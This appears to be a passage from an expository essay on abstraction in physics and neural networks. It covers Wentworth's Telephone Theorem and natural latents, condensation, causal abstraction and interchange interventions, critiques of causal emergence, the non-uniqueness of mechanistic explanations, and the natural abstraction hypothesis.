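The proof starts from the fact that passing a message on can't create information about the original, so the mutual information between $M_0$ and $M_n$ never rises. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Each version then contains almost exactly as much information about the original as the next, which is possible only if some function of one version nearly always equals some function of the next. Wentworth calls such an equality a *deterministic constraint*.

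If each player passes on a yes-or-no answer correctly 99% of the time, the answer is right about 57% of the time after 100 players and barely more often than a coin toss after 300. Even small errors at each step are therefore usually enough to lose the answer over a long line. But if the players never change the number of words in the message, that number survives down a line of any length.

There is an exception when many copies travel together. Cut two pieces of string to match an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of typical size $\sigma$ in every cut. Each string drifts further from the original, but the average of all the strings in a generation doesn't drift indefinitely. The errors in generation $k$ contribute $\sigma^2/2^k$ to the variance of the average, so after $n$ generations the total is

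$$\sigma^2\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{2^n}\right) = \sigma^2\left(1 - 2^{-n}\right)$$

which never exceeds $\sigma^2$. The average length is the constraint that carries the information, though it becomes exact only in the limit.

One reader commented that the mathematics looked "pretty tautological", which is a fair description of the proof. You can always take $f_n(M_n)$ to be the list of probabilities for $M_0$ given $M_n$, which makes the first half of the theorem true by definition. The second half holds because you can't keep losing information forever. Although the proof is simple, the theorem can still help people look in the right place.

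A more serious limitation is that the surviving summary needn't be small. If every player copies a book perfectly, the summary is the whole book. Similarly, if the gas were perfectly isolated and followed exact, reversible laws, its molecules' positions and velocities at any later time would determine the original ones, so the complete microscopic state would survive. Energy stands out only because real gases are exposed to noise and real observers have limited precision. The theorem therefore can't explain why a few numbers are enough for a gas. That depends on facts about chaos and noise that somebody has to establish for each system.

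### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work, with David Lorell, replaces the long line of messages with two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. These might be two well-separated regions of a gas. The two conditions for a variable $\Lambda$ to be a *natural latent* over them have exact forms. The first, *mediation*, makes the parts independent once you know $\Lambda$:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

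The second, *redundancy*, lets you recover $\Lambda$ from either part alone:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions for a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in either region, and anyone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one region's molecules by studying the other's. $\Lambda$ must include all the information the parts share to satisfy mediation, and no other information to satisfy redundancy.

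Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use the definition to ask when one agent can express its concepts in terms of another's. Call the agents Alice and Bob. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything that might happen in $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- They divide what they observe into the same two parts.
- Each of them has a hidden variable that satisfies mediation, and so accounts for all the dependence between the parts.

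Bob's variable can otherwise be anything. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Suppose that Alice's variable is natural, and fix a value of Bob's. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent. But Alice can compute her variable from either one and always gets the same answer. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Bob's value must fix hers. For the other direction, Bob can use all of $X_1$ or all of $X_2$ as his variable, because each trivially accounts for the dependence. For a guarantee to cover these choices, Alice must be able to compute her variable from either part, which is redundancy.

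Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's variable determines Alice's. The reverse is guaranteed only if Bob's variable is natural too. Bob's variable may also contain far more than Alice's. If he tracks every molecule in the left half of the box, her temperature is a function of what he tracks, but somebody still has to find that function and compute it. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about language, where the theorem shows that a translation exists in principle, but the agents must still work out which words refer to which variables.

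### A biased coin

No exact natural latent exists for most pairs of variables, so the approximate case matters more. Consider a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only roughly. If $p$ is the chance of heads, the fraction of heads in one batch typically misses it by

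$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{1000}}$$

which is about 0.016 for a fair coin and 0.014 for one that lands heads 70% of the time. Each batch therefore recovers the bias to about 0.015.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about a simpler quantity, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair, because with any other coin the two batches nearly always have the same majority. The approximate version of the theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias can be uncertain about the majority by at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is about 0.12 bits, compared with a full bit for someone who knows nothing. The bound is useful because it applies to a finite number of flips.

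The bias itself is harder to fit into the definition, because it is a real number and no batch of 1,000 flips can determine it exactly. Rounding the bias makes one condition easier to meet and the other harder. If you round to the nearest hundredth, the rounded value still accounts for nearly all the dependence between the batches, but one batch isn't enough to work it out. If you round to the nearest tenth, one batch gives the right value about nine times in ten. But a coin described as "0.7" might have a bias of 0.66 or 0.74, so seeing 740 heads in the first batch would still change what you expect from the second.

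Longer batches don't entirely solve this. One batch of 1,000 flips gives about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and a second batch of the same size adds about half a bit. The second batch adds about the same amount when both batches are larger. The bias is a sensible high-level variable for a coin, so this suggests that requiring errors to be small in bits is a demanding standard for quantities that vary continuously.

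With very few flips of a biased coin, there may be no natural latent. For three single flips, you would have to be able to compute the latent from any one of them. A flip has only two outcomes, so the latent could be little more than a copy of that flip, and you can't reliably work out one flip from another. The bias isn't a natural latent here because no single flip reveals it, even though the flips are independent once you know the bias.

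### Theorems and claims

The most thorough criticism of the programme came before the 2025 theorem. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote out formal proofs of several results, including the Telephone Theorem, and compared the results with the claims Wentworth had based on them. They found that several key claims were unproven, that the theorems mostly described infinite limits although people form abstractions about finite systems, and that no one had run major experiments. They also worried that the definitions depended on the choice of low-level variables.

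Wentworth accepted much of this. He agreed about the infinite limits and said finite cases had turned out harder than he expected. He also admitted he had been assuming that long-range information would reduce to a few numbers, an intuition from physics that might not hold in general.

He did not accept the point about the choice of variables. He argued that the world already has a strongly preferred division into local patches, because physical influences travel through space from one place to the next, and that how you describe each patch makes no difference. Jenner replied that physicists often describe a body by its centre of mass and the distances of its particles from that centre, a reasonable description that isn't local. The disagreement matters for the 2025 theorem because the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on the two parts.

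Whether a natural latent exists can also depend on how the system is divided into parts. It is impossible to tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, so redundancy fails if the parts are atoms. Large pieces of the animal work better, as do snapshots taken at different times. A precisely engineered machine is harder, because its overall state may depend on the positions of many components together and so can't be read from any one of them. Wentworth has acknowledged that it is too strict for everyday concepts to require that the variable can be determined from each part alone, and too lax to require only that it can be determined from all the parts but one, taken together. He has been looking for a condition in between.

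Soares was harsher about an earlier theorem. It concerns a large collection of variables, such as the features of all the windows in a city. You pick one variable at random, forget its value, draw a new value consistent with the others, and repeat this indefinitely. Information that survives must be stored in more than one place. Wentworth claimed that once you know what survives, nothing else you know about the collection gives you further information about variables sufficiently far along an infinite list. Soares objected that a city has finitely many windows, and that in a finite collection, repeated redrawing eventually erases anything the other variables determine only approximately. The theorem therefore had nothing useful to offer in the cases he cared about, though he thought someone could probably repair it.

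The 2025 theorem partly answers this objection. It covers two parts of a finite world and gives explicit error bounds without taking a limit. This is possible because Wentworth and Lorell prove something weaker than the early programme was meant to show, which was that the world supplies a small set of good summaries. They show what follows if a natural latent exists, and they say that often none does. Measurements are needed to find out how common good approximate natural latents are in cells, brains or economies, and whether different minds actually settle on them.

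Natural latents, as Wentworth concedes, may reveal little about the laws that relate them, and a comparison with closed variables shows why. Both conditions on a natural latent concern what two parts share, not how anything changes. In the two-chamber gas, snapshots taken very far apart in time share only what the dynamics conserve, such as the total number of molecules. They don't share the count in one chamber, although that is the variable with an interesting law. That count passes the closure test, and its law gives the chances that it will rise or fall. But closure can be tested only after somebody has proposed a variable, and trivial variables also pass, so the two tests are complementary. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) treats closure as a special case of causal abstraction, a broader framework that also covers interventions.

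### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* addresses much the same problem as natural latents but starts from how to store information. Suppose someone files notes on many topics so that anyone with a question about some of them can pull out every relevant note and as little else as possible. A fact that bears on three topics goes into one note with three tags. The filing system is good if, for any selection of topics, the notes you have to read are hardly longer in total than the shortest possible description of those topics.

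This approach handles cases without a natural latent. Suppose three people each draw a picture. The first and second pictures share a pattern of green lines, the second and third share red lines, and the first and third share blue lines. The pictures are far from independent, but no colour appears in all three, so no informative variable can be worked out from each picture alone. A good filing system has one note for each colour, tagged with the two pictures that contain it. Someone interested in the first picture reads only the green and blue notes. An exact natural latent corresponds to the simplest arrangement, in which one note is tagged with every part and each of the others with only one.

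Condensation also replaces a yes-or-no condition with a measure, the amount of unnecessary reading, so people can compare two sets of variables even when neither is exact. Eisenstat proves that filing systems close enough to the minimum must approximately agree on the shared information, a result broadly similar to Wentworth and Lorell's. But his theory needs a comparable starting point, because somebody has to supply the list of topics before anyone can judge how well the notes are filed.

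## When a high-level description explains: interventions and causes

A description that predicts perfectly can still be a poor explanation. In his 1975 essay *Philosophy and Our Mental Life*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a board with two holes, a square one an inch across and a round one an inch in diameter. A peg with a square end, 15/16 of an inch wide, goes through the square hole but not the round one. Someone with unlimited computing power could list the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board, and calculate that no way of pushing the peg gets it through the round hole. Putnam thought this calculation, though correct, would be at best a terrible explanation, because it buries the few facts that matter. These are that the peg and the board are rigid, and that the diagonal of the peg's end is $\tfrac{15}{16}\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.33 inches, which is wider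 than the round hole.

The geometry also tells you what would happen with a different peg. A steel one of the same size would get stuck too, and one with a diagonal of less than an inch would go through. Closure and natural latents don't settle questions like these, because they concern what an observer can infer about a system that nobody disturbs. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one. To explain the storm, you need to know what would change it. An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside and lets the rest of the system respond. (An agent reasoning about its own actions isn't outside the system, which causes separate problems.)

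### What makes the difference

Philosophers have tried to say what the particle account gets wrong. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) retells an example from Stephen Yablo. A trainer teaches a bird to peck at anything red, then shows it a crimson target, and it pecks. Crimson was enough to cause the peck, but naming crimson as the cause wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target. Yablo requires *proportionality*, meaning that a cause should include enough to bring about the effect and little more. "Coloured" would include too little, since the bird doesn't peck at green.

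James Woodward's *conditional irrelevance* applies the same idea to whole sets of variables. The details are conditionally irrelevant to an effect if intervening on them makes no difference to the effect as long as the high-level variables stay fixed. For example, if you hold fixed the number of molecules in a box, the box's volume and the temperature, you can rearrange the molecules in almost any way without changing the pressure for more than a moment. Conditional irrelevance resembles information closure, but it concerns what happens when someone changes the details instead of only observing them.

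In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens starts with a full causal account from which the effect follows, then makes it less specific for as long as the effect still follows. For the peg, this removes the grain of the wood, then the fact that it is wood, until only rigidity and a diagonal of more than an inch are left. The properties that remain are the ones that made a difference to the effect. Taken alone, this procedure goes too far, because "the peg was too wide or someone had glued a plate over the hole" is even less specific, and the effect still follows from it. Strevens therefore requires that all the ways of satisfying the description work through similar causal processes.

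Someone who prefers the low-level account can reply that it is still the complete one, because it covers everything the geometry does and also explains why wood is rigid and how much the peg dents when you hit it. Elliott Sober argued similarly in 1999 that the high-level explanation covers more cases, the low-level one gives more detail about each, and science has no objective rule for preferring one to the other.

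The reply is right about what the particle account contains. But nobody can use that account to find out what would happen with a slightly narrower peg without first supplying the variable "width". Similarly, we can't use a simulation of every atom in a garden to learn about the apple tree until we have a rule for finding the tree.

### Matching interventions at two levels

Proportionality and conditional irrelevance are standards for judging a proposed cause. *Causal abstraction* turns them into a checkable relation between two complete models.

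A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for each one that gives its value from the values of others. To intervene on a variable, replace its rule with a fixed value and leave the other rules alone. Now take a low-level model $\mathcal{L}$ and a high-level model $\mathcal{H}$. Two translations connect them. One, $\tau$, turns each low-level state into a high-level state, as when you compute a temperature from the molecules' speeds. The other, $\omega$, turns each permitted low-level intervention into a high-level one. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, call $\mathcal{H}$ an *exact transformation* of $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every permitted intervention $i$,

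$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

where the subscript means "after this intervention". On the left, you intervene on the details, let the low-level model run and then summarise the result. On the right, you translate the intervention first and run only the high-level model. Both routes have to end in the same place. (If the models involve chance, they have to end in the same probability distribution.) For a gas, you could work out how a flame changes every molecule's motion and then compute the pressure, or you could raise the temperature in the gas law.

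Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate failure with a real case. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and researchers put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher totals increased the risk, while others found the opposite. The total adds together two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, which according to the medical consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues cite have opposite effects. (Later doubts about whether raising HDL protects anyone don't affect the logic.) Suppose, purely for illustration, that

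$$\text{risk} = 2 \times \text{LDL} - \text{HDL}$$

A diet that raises total cholesterol by 20 through LDL adds 40 to the risk, while one that raises it by 20 through HDL subtracts 20. The intervention "raise total cholesterol by 20" therefore has no definite effect on risk, and a high-level model containing only total cholesterol and risk cannot be right for both diets.

The total might still predict risk very well. In some population, LDL and HDL might rise and fall together, with LDL varying three times as much. If so, people whose total is 20 higher have 15 more LDL and 5 more HDL, and their risk is always 25 higher. Someone could use the total to forecast risk without error in that population and still be wrong about how each diet would change risk.

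*Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) traces the ambiguity to the instruction itself. LDL and HDL add up to the total by definition, so anyone who sets the total has to disconnect at least one of them from its usual causes, and the instruction doesn't specify which. For a similar set-up, *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that reversing the arrow, so that heart disease causes total cholesterol, also gives an invalid model, even though the two are correlated.

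You can repair the model either by keeping LDL and HDL as separate variables or by restricting the interventions, for instance to diets that always change the two in a ratio of three to one. The total also works without any restriction if both kinds have the same effect. If the risk were $2 \times \text{LDL} + 2 \times \text{HDL}$, adding 20 to the total would add 40 to the risk, however the 20 was split between LDL and HDL. So an abstraction is valid for particular interventions, much as a summary is good for particular queries.

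In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) worry about this freedom to choose interventions. They show that exact transformations can connect models most people would consider very different, partly because a well-chosen probability distribution can hide the differences and partly because one can choose $\omega$ separately from $\tau$. In their stricter definitions, the translation of states determines the translation of interventions. The strictest, *constructive abstraction*, also gives each high-level variable its own non-overlapping group of low-level variables.

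One of their examples has 99 voters, in three groups of 33, and a campaign that can show either or both of two advertisements. Members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities, so a high-level model can replace the voters with three group totals and still correctly predict what happens when the campaign shows an advertisement. The model works as long as nobody can intervene on single voters. If someone forced the third voter to vote yes, that voter's group total could still be anything from 1 to 33, so it would be unclear what the intervention meant at the high level.

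### Swapping internal states

In a neural network, researchers can carry out such interventions exactly and as often as they like. Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and you suspect that it first computes $a+b$, stores the result in a particular group of units, and then adds $c$. Given 1, 2, 3, it outputs 6. To test your hypothesis, you run it on 4, 5, 7 and copy the state of those units, which should represent 9. You then run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the state of those units with the copied one when the computation reaches them. If you are right, the network will output 9 + 3 = 12.

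This is an *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching. Other hypotheses predict other results. If the units stored $b+c$, they would now hold 12 and the output would be 13. If the network didn't use the units, it would still output 6. The choice of numbers matters, because if the second run had been on 4, 5, 6, the $b+c$ hypothesis would also have predicted an output of 12. Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. In the talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) stressed that the inserted state is always one the network reaches on some input, unlike the states produced by pushing its activity in an arbitrary direction.

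The test can reject an algorithm that gets every answer right. Consider a small network from Geiger and colleagues that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden units compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = x_1 + x_2$$

and its output is half their sum. Geiger and colleagues simplify it to an algorithm that decides which number is larger and then outputs that number, and they present the result as a causal abstraction. It gives the right output for every input. But take $h_1$ and $h_2$ from a run on 7 and 1, where they are 6 and 0, and insert them into a run on 3 and 5. The algorithm, now set to "the first is larger", outputs 3. The network outputs (6 + 0 + 8)/2 = 7. Its hidden units carry the size of the difference as well as its sign, so an accurate high-level account has to include the size.

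Their main example does pass. In the *hierarchical equality* task, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that separate groups of units would store those two results. Three possible shapes give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of inputs when a swap involves one other run and 531,441 when it involves two. They confirmed with code that the network and the algorithm agreed under all the interventions.

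Trained networks are less tidy. In a network that learned the task from examples, no group of units matched an intermediate result directly, but a match appeared after the researchers rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer. To see why that can help, suppose two units store two yes-or-no answers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, on axes tilted by 20 degrees. The first unit reads 0.94 when only $x_1$ is 1, 0.34 when only $x_2$ is 1, and 1.28 when both are. If you swap that unit, you disturb both answers. If you tilt the axes back, swap one coordinate and then restore the tilt, you change one answer and leave the other alone. The method that searches for such rotations is called *distributed alignment search*. (Which units or directions researchers should test in the first place is a separate dispute.)

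### Can a high-level description carry more causal information?

The high-level models described so far leave out detail without introducing errors, but nothing yet implies that they are better than low-level models in any causal sense. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues made the bolder claim that a high-level description can carry more causal information than the detail it summarises. They call this *causal emergence*.

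Their measure, *effective information*, is the mutual information between a system's current state and its next state in an imagined experiment that sets the system to each of its states equally often. One of Hoel's examples is a system with four states. From any of the first three, it moves to each of those three with probability 1/3. From the fourth, it always stays there.

All four states are equally common after one step. Knowing that you set the system to the fourth state tells you exactly where it will be next, which is worth 2 bits. Knowing that you set it to one of the others only narrows four possibilities down to three, which is worth $\log_2 \tfrac{4}{3}$, or about 0.415 bits. The average is

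$$\frac{3 \times 0.415 + 2}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

Merging the first three states into one gives a system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. Setting the two states equally often gives exactly 1 bit, so the high-level description appears to gain about 0.19 bits.

Critics object that the gain comes from changing the experiment. Setting each of the four states equally often puts the system in the merged state three-quarters of the time. If you set the two high-level states with those same frequencies, the high-level effective information is also 0.81 bits. If you instead set each of the first three states a sixth of the time and the fourth half the time, the low-level effective information rises to 1 bit. When the frequencies match, the two levels have equal effective information in this example, and in general the high level can never have more, because summarising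 a state can't create information about what follows.

A defender can answer that equal frequencies are a fair way to examine each model in its own terms, since the result measures how well someone could steer the system with that model's controls. But no choice of frequencies yields more than 1 bit at either level, so a skilled experimenter could steer equally well with either description. The high-level description does have a shorter list of controls, because it drops the choice between the first three states, which has no effect on what happens next. Conditional irrelevance is already a reason to drop that choice, without any claim that causal power appears at the higher level.

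### Too many explanations

So far, we have called an explanation good if its interventions match those of the system. But many different explanations may pass this test, which is a serious problem. Putnam (1988) and the philosopher John Searle (1992) raised an early form of it. If running a program requires only that someone can map an object's successive states onto the program's, then almost anything runs almost any program. Many philosophers hoped to prevent this by requiring the causes to match too.

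Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it doesn't if the mapping can be as complicated as you like. Their theorem covers any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
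- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

Under these conditions, some reversible mapping makes the network pass every interchange test for the algorithm. Each internal state identifies its input, so the mapping can act as a huge lookup table that labels the state with the value the algorithm would have computed for that input. Swaps succeed because the table can also supply a state that leads to whatever output the test requires.

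Sutter and colleagues then checked whether mappings like this can be learned. They trained small networks on hierarchical equality and compared rotations with flexible non-linear mappings. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, as in earlier work. This drop would normally suggest that the third layer no longer stored the intermediate results in an accessible form. With non-linear mappings, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, and it was above 80% even for untrained networks with random weights.

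Their second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear mappings reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

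These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. An untrained model can't identify who received the mango, so that ability must have come from the mapping, which the researchers had trained on the algorithm's answers. A further experiment supports this reading, because accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the mapping's training data.

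Training also failed to find a mapping that should exist according to the theorem. One algorithm for hierarchical equality stores the first shape and works out everything else at the end. Its accuracy stayed near 50% even with non-linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues think their mapping wasn't powerful enough.

The trouble has other sources besides complicated mappings. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" holds.

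Méloux and colleagues started from the network and found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly without the rest. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret the units of each subnetwork as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed every interchange test, and each passed in at least one place. Most of these explanations contradict one another, because they propose different steps or put the same steps in different units.

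As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful placement of an algorithm. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off at about four functions. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that worked.

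XOR is an extreme case because, apart from added noise, it has only four possible inputs. A swap can produce only a few distinct situations, so swaps provide little evidence for distinguishing one algorithm from another. Realistic tasks put far more constraints on an explanation, and a network that performs many of them has less spare capacity. Still, Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show this.

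### Proposed restrictions

The simplest response is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. This rules out lookup tables, and in the Pythia experiments the accuracy of linear mappings followed the model's performance during training much more closely. But researchers have found networks that store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear search would miss. The restriction also allows some false successes, because a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model it was supposed to describe. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without good reason to expect linear storage, researchers have to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and that nobody has a principled way to do this.

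Méloux and colleagues found that favoring simplicity by choosing the smallest subnetwork still didn't single out one explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and testing it against several standards at once. They also take seriously the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use both.

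Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They agree that a network implements any algorithm that some mapping connects to it, since the mapping in principle lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every such implementation explains much. For example, a circuit for hierarchical equality might check whether the first pair match and separately compute the final answer from all four shapes in one step, without ever checking the second pair separately. You could still work out whether the second pair match from the two values the circuit computes, so under a suitable translation it implements the pair-by-pair algorithm.

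They see little more to demand for a fixed set of inputs. But people usually want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't seen. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs should also be able to solve it with arrows, if she can tell up from down. An explanation that correctly predicts such new cases is better than one that only fits the original ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments in which variables located with linear mappings helped predict how language models would handle variations on a task, such as a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. By this standard, the mapping that failed on unfamiliar names was a poor explanation.

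Several proposals from 2026 would have researchers claim less. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that every study should state what quantity it measures, what interventions it allows and which explanations its evidence can't distinguish. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. Predicting refusals from a layer's activity shows only that the layer contains information about refusal. If changing the activity changes how often the chatbot refuses, the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested, but it may not be the only mechanism, and the result may not hold for a new kind of attack.

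An intervention can have a clear effect and still mislead researchers about what a component does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover, which suggests that the sudden silencing disturbed other circuits. In language models, an intervention can instead underestimate a component's effect, because later components sometimes partly compensate when researchers disable an earlier one. Hu and colleagues recommend working out in advance which other quantities should and shouldn't change if the hypothesis about the component is correct.

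Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying it. They make variants of each network by altering only parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether one network's internal states are as similar to the other network's as to those of its own variants. They tried this on six hand-written methods for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each method. Networks that used the same method scored high. Different sorting methods scored 0.43 against one another on average, while sorting methods scored 0.01 against counting methods.

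On the task of predicting who receives an object, Sun and Toneva's average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, in line with earlier findings that the two families solve the task differently. But the test still depends on the earlier choices. It compares internal states by how well a linear mapping turns one into the other, and to make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on other researchers' accounts of which components mattered. If several incompatible accounts are equally good, the result could depend on which one they used.

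Generalisation can't always decide between explanations. The two ways of building XOR agree on all four possible inputs, so no new input can separate them. Geiger, Harding and Icard also want explanations to predict how a system will change with further training, and the two could differ there. If a network stores "at least one input is true" as an intermediate result, it might learn faster than a network that doesn't when a new task needs that result.

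## Whether the system or the observer fixes the right abstraction

Two different accounts of a network that computes XOR can pass every test, so it isn't obvious that a system has one right high-level description. Wentworth thinks that in most cases the world does settle which high-level variables are right, whoever is asking. He set out this view as the *natural abstraction hypothesis* in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), which divides it into three claims:

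- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly everything about the system that matters far away from it.
- *Convergence*: many different kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.
- *Human compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

Each claim can be true without the next. The curvature of spacetime summarises gravity extremely well. But Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, points out that a creature might never learn about it, because Newton's laws are enough for its purposes or its brain can't handle the mathematics. Learners can also converge on an abstraction that people don't use. Image classifiers with different designs have learned to rely on the same faint pixel patterns, which mean nothing to people.

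People also have concepts that minds in general probably wouldn't share. One commenter on Harwood's essay gives the metre as an example. Other cultures measured in cubits or yards, though all of them had the concept of distance. Chan, Lang and Jenner distinguish a further claim, that Wentworth's mathematics of redundant information correctly describes natural abstractions. This claim could be wrong even if the other three claims are right.

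Wentworth proposed a different experiment for each of his three claims. The test of abstractability is to simulate a realistic system in detail and measure how much information about one part is still present far away. The test of human compatibility is to check whether that information resembles anything people have words for. The test of convergence is to train learners in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known, then look for those abstractions inside the learners. The first two tests need a practical way to compute the information present far away, and attempts to build one have mostly been disappointing, so most of the available evidence concerns convergence.

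### Different senses, different goals

Harwood thinks two minds share an abstraction almost entirely because the minds are alike. He argues this by removing the similarities one at a time. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". Someone who has never seen a laptop won't have a concept of one. A system with unlimited memory can store what to do in every situation, so it may not need abstractions.

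To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood describes a game on a six-by-six grid whose squares start out black or white at random. A player moves a cursor and can flip the color of the square under it. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. The players are otherwise identical, and neither has enough memory to store a separate rule for each square. Harwood expects the first to learn "top half" and "bottom half" and the second to learn "rim" and "middle".

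One reply is to put both players on the same board. Each then has to predict the other's moves, so a capable player would learn all four concepts. The game is also a limited test because its squares are random and independent. No region helps to predict another, so by Wentworth's standard the grid contains no abstraction to find, and the players can only get their categories from their goals. A better test would use a world with its own structure and give the players goals that require dividing that world in ways its structure doesn't suggest.

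A defender of the hypothesis answered Harwood more generally, arguing that minds do need roughly the same environment to converge, but that differences in senses matter less as minds become more capable. People can't see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts once people could build detectors. Differences in goals shouldn't matter much either, provided the goals reward general-purpose ability and the minds achieve it. The defender said it would count against the hypothesis if such minds still failed to converge.

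The defender also said that a mind doesn't have to use natural abstractions. It could instead simulate everything at the quantum level, or learn from an enormous number of examples. Natural abstractions are the way to reason both correctly and efficiently, and according to the hypothesis, they form a discrete set. Weaker minds use different parts of the set, but their concepts shouldn't vary continuously from one mind to the next.

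This makes the hypothesis easier to test, as long as researchers measure general ability without looking at a mind's concepts. Otherwise they could dismiss any mind with strange concepts as not general enough. Harwood also objects to the word "natural". People can understand what a honeybee's dance means, but only because researchers spent years working it out. He doesn't think this should count as two minds naturally converging.

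### Would a being that followed single molecules need pressure?

Pressure is one of the best examples for the hypothesis, so any dependence on the observer here would matter. Suppose someone wants to know only where one particular molecule of the gas will be in a minute. Wentworth answers that the usual variables still contain everything useful, because the molecule's position is part of the later state of the gas, and chaos makes the finer details useless for predicting that state.

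This is right, but it shows only that the usual variables are enough. In a box of gas at rest, the molecule is equally likely to be almost anywhere, whatever the pressure, so you need only the shape of the box to forecast its position. To forecast its speed, you need the temperature and the molecule's mass. Someone interested only in the molecule's position and speed would have no reason to invent pressure.

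Wentworth accepts that the natural summaries of a system depend on what an observer can detect. He expects this to matter less for minds that don't know in advance what they will want. For example, in a game that reveals how to win only near the end, a good player spends the early part collecting resources and information that would help with almost any goal. A mind in this position has reason to learn many abstractions and to be able to pick up others when it needs them.

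Better instruments wouldn't help much in predicting the path of a single gas molecule. Collisions magnify errors so quickly that predicting the path through each additional collision takes two or three more decimal places of precision. A molecule collides several thousand times in a microsecond, so predicting its path for that long would take more than 10,000 decimal places, which quantum mechanics rules out. To forecast even a microsecond ahead, any physical being, whatever its senses, has to use the gas's large-scale variables.

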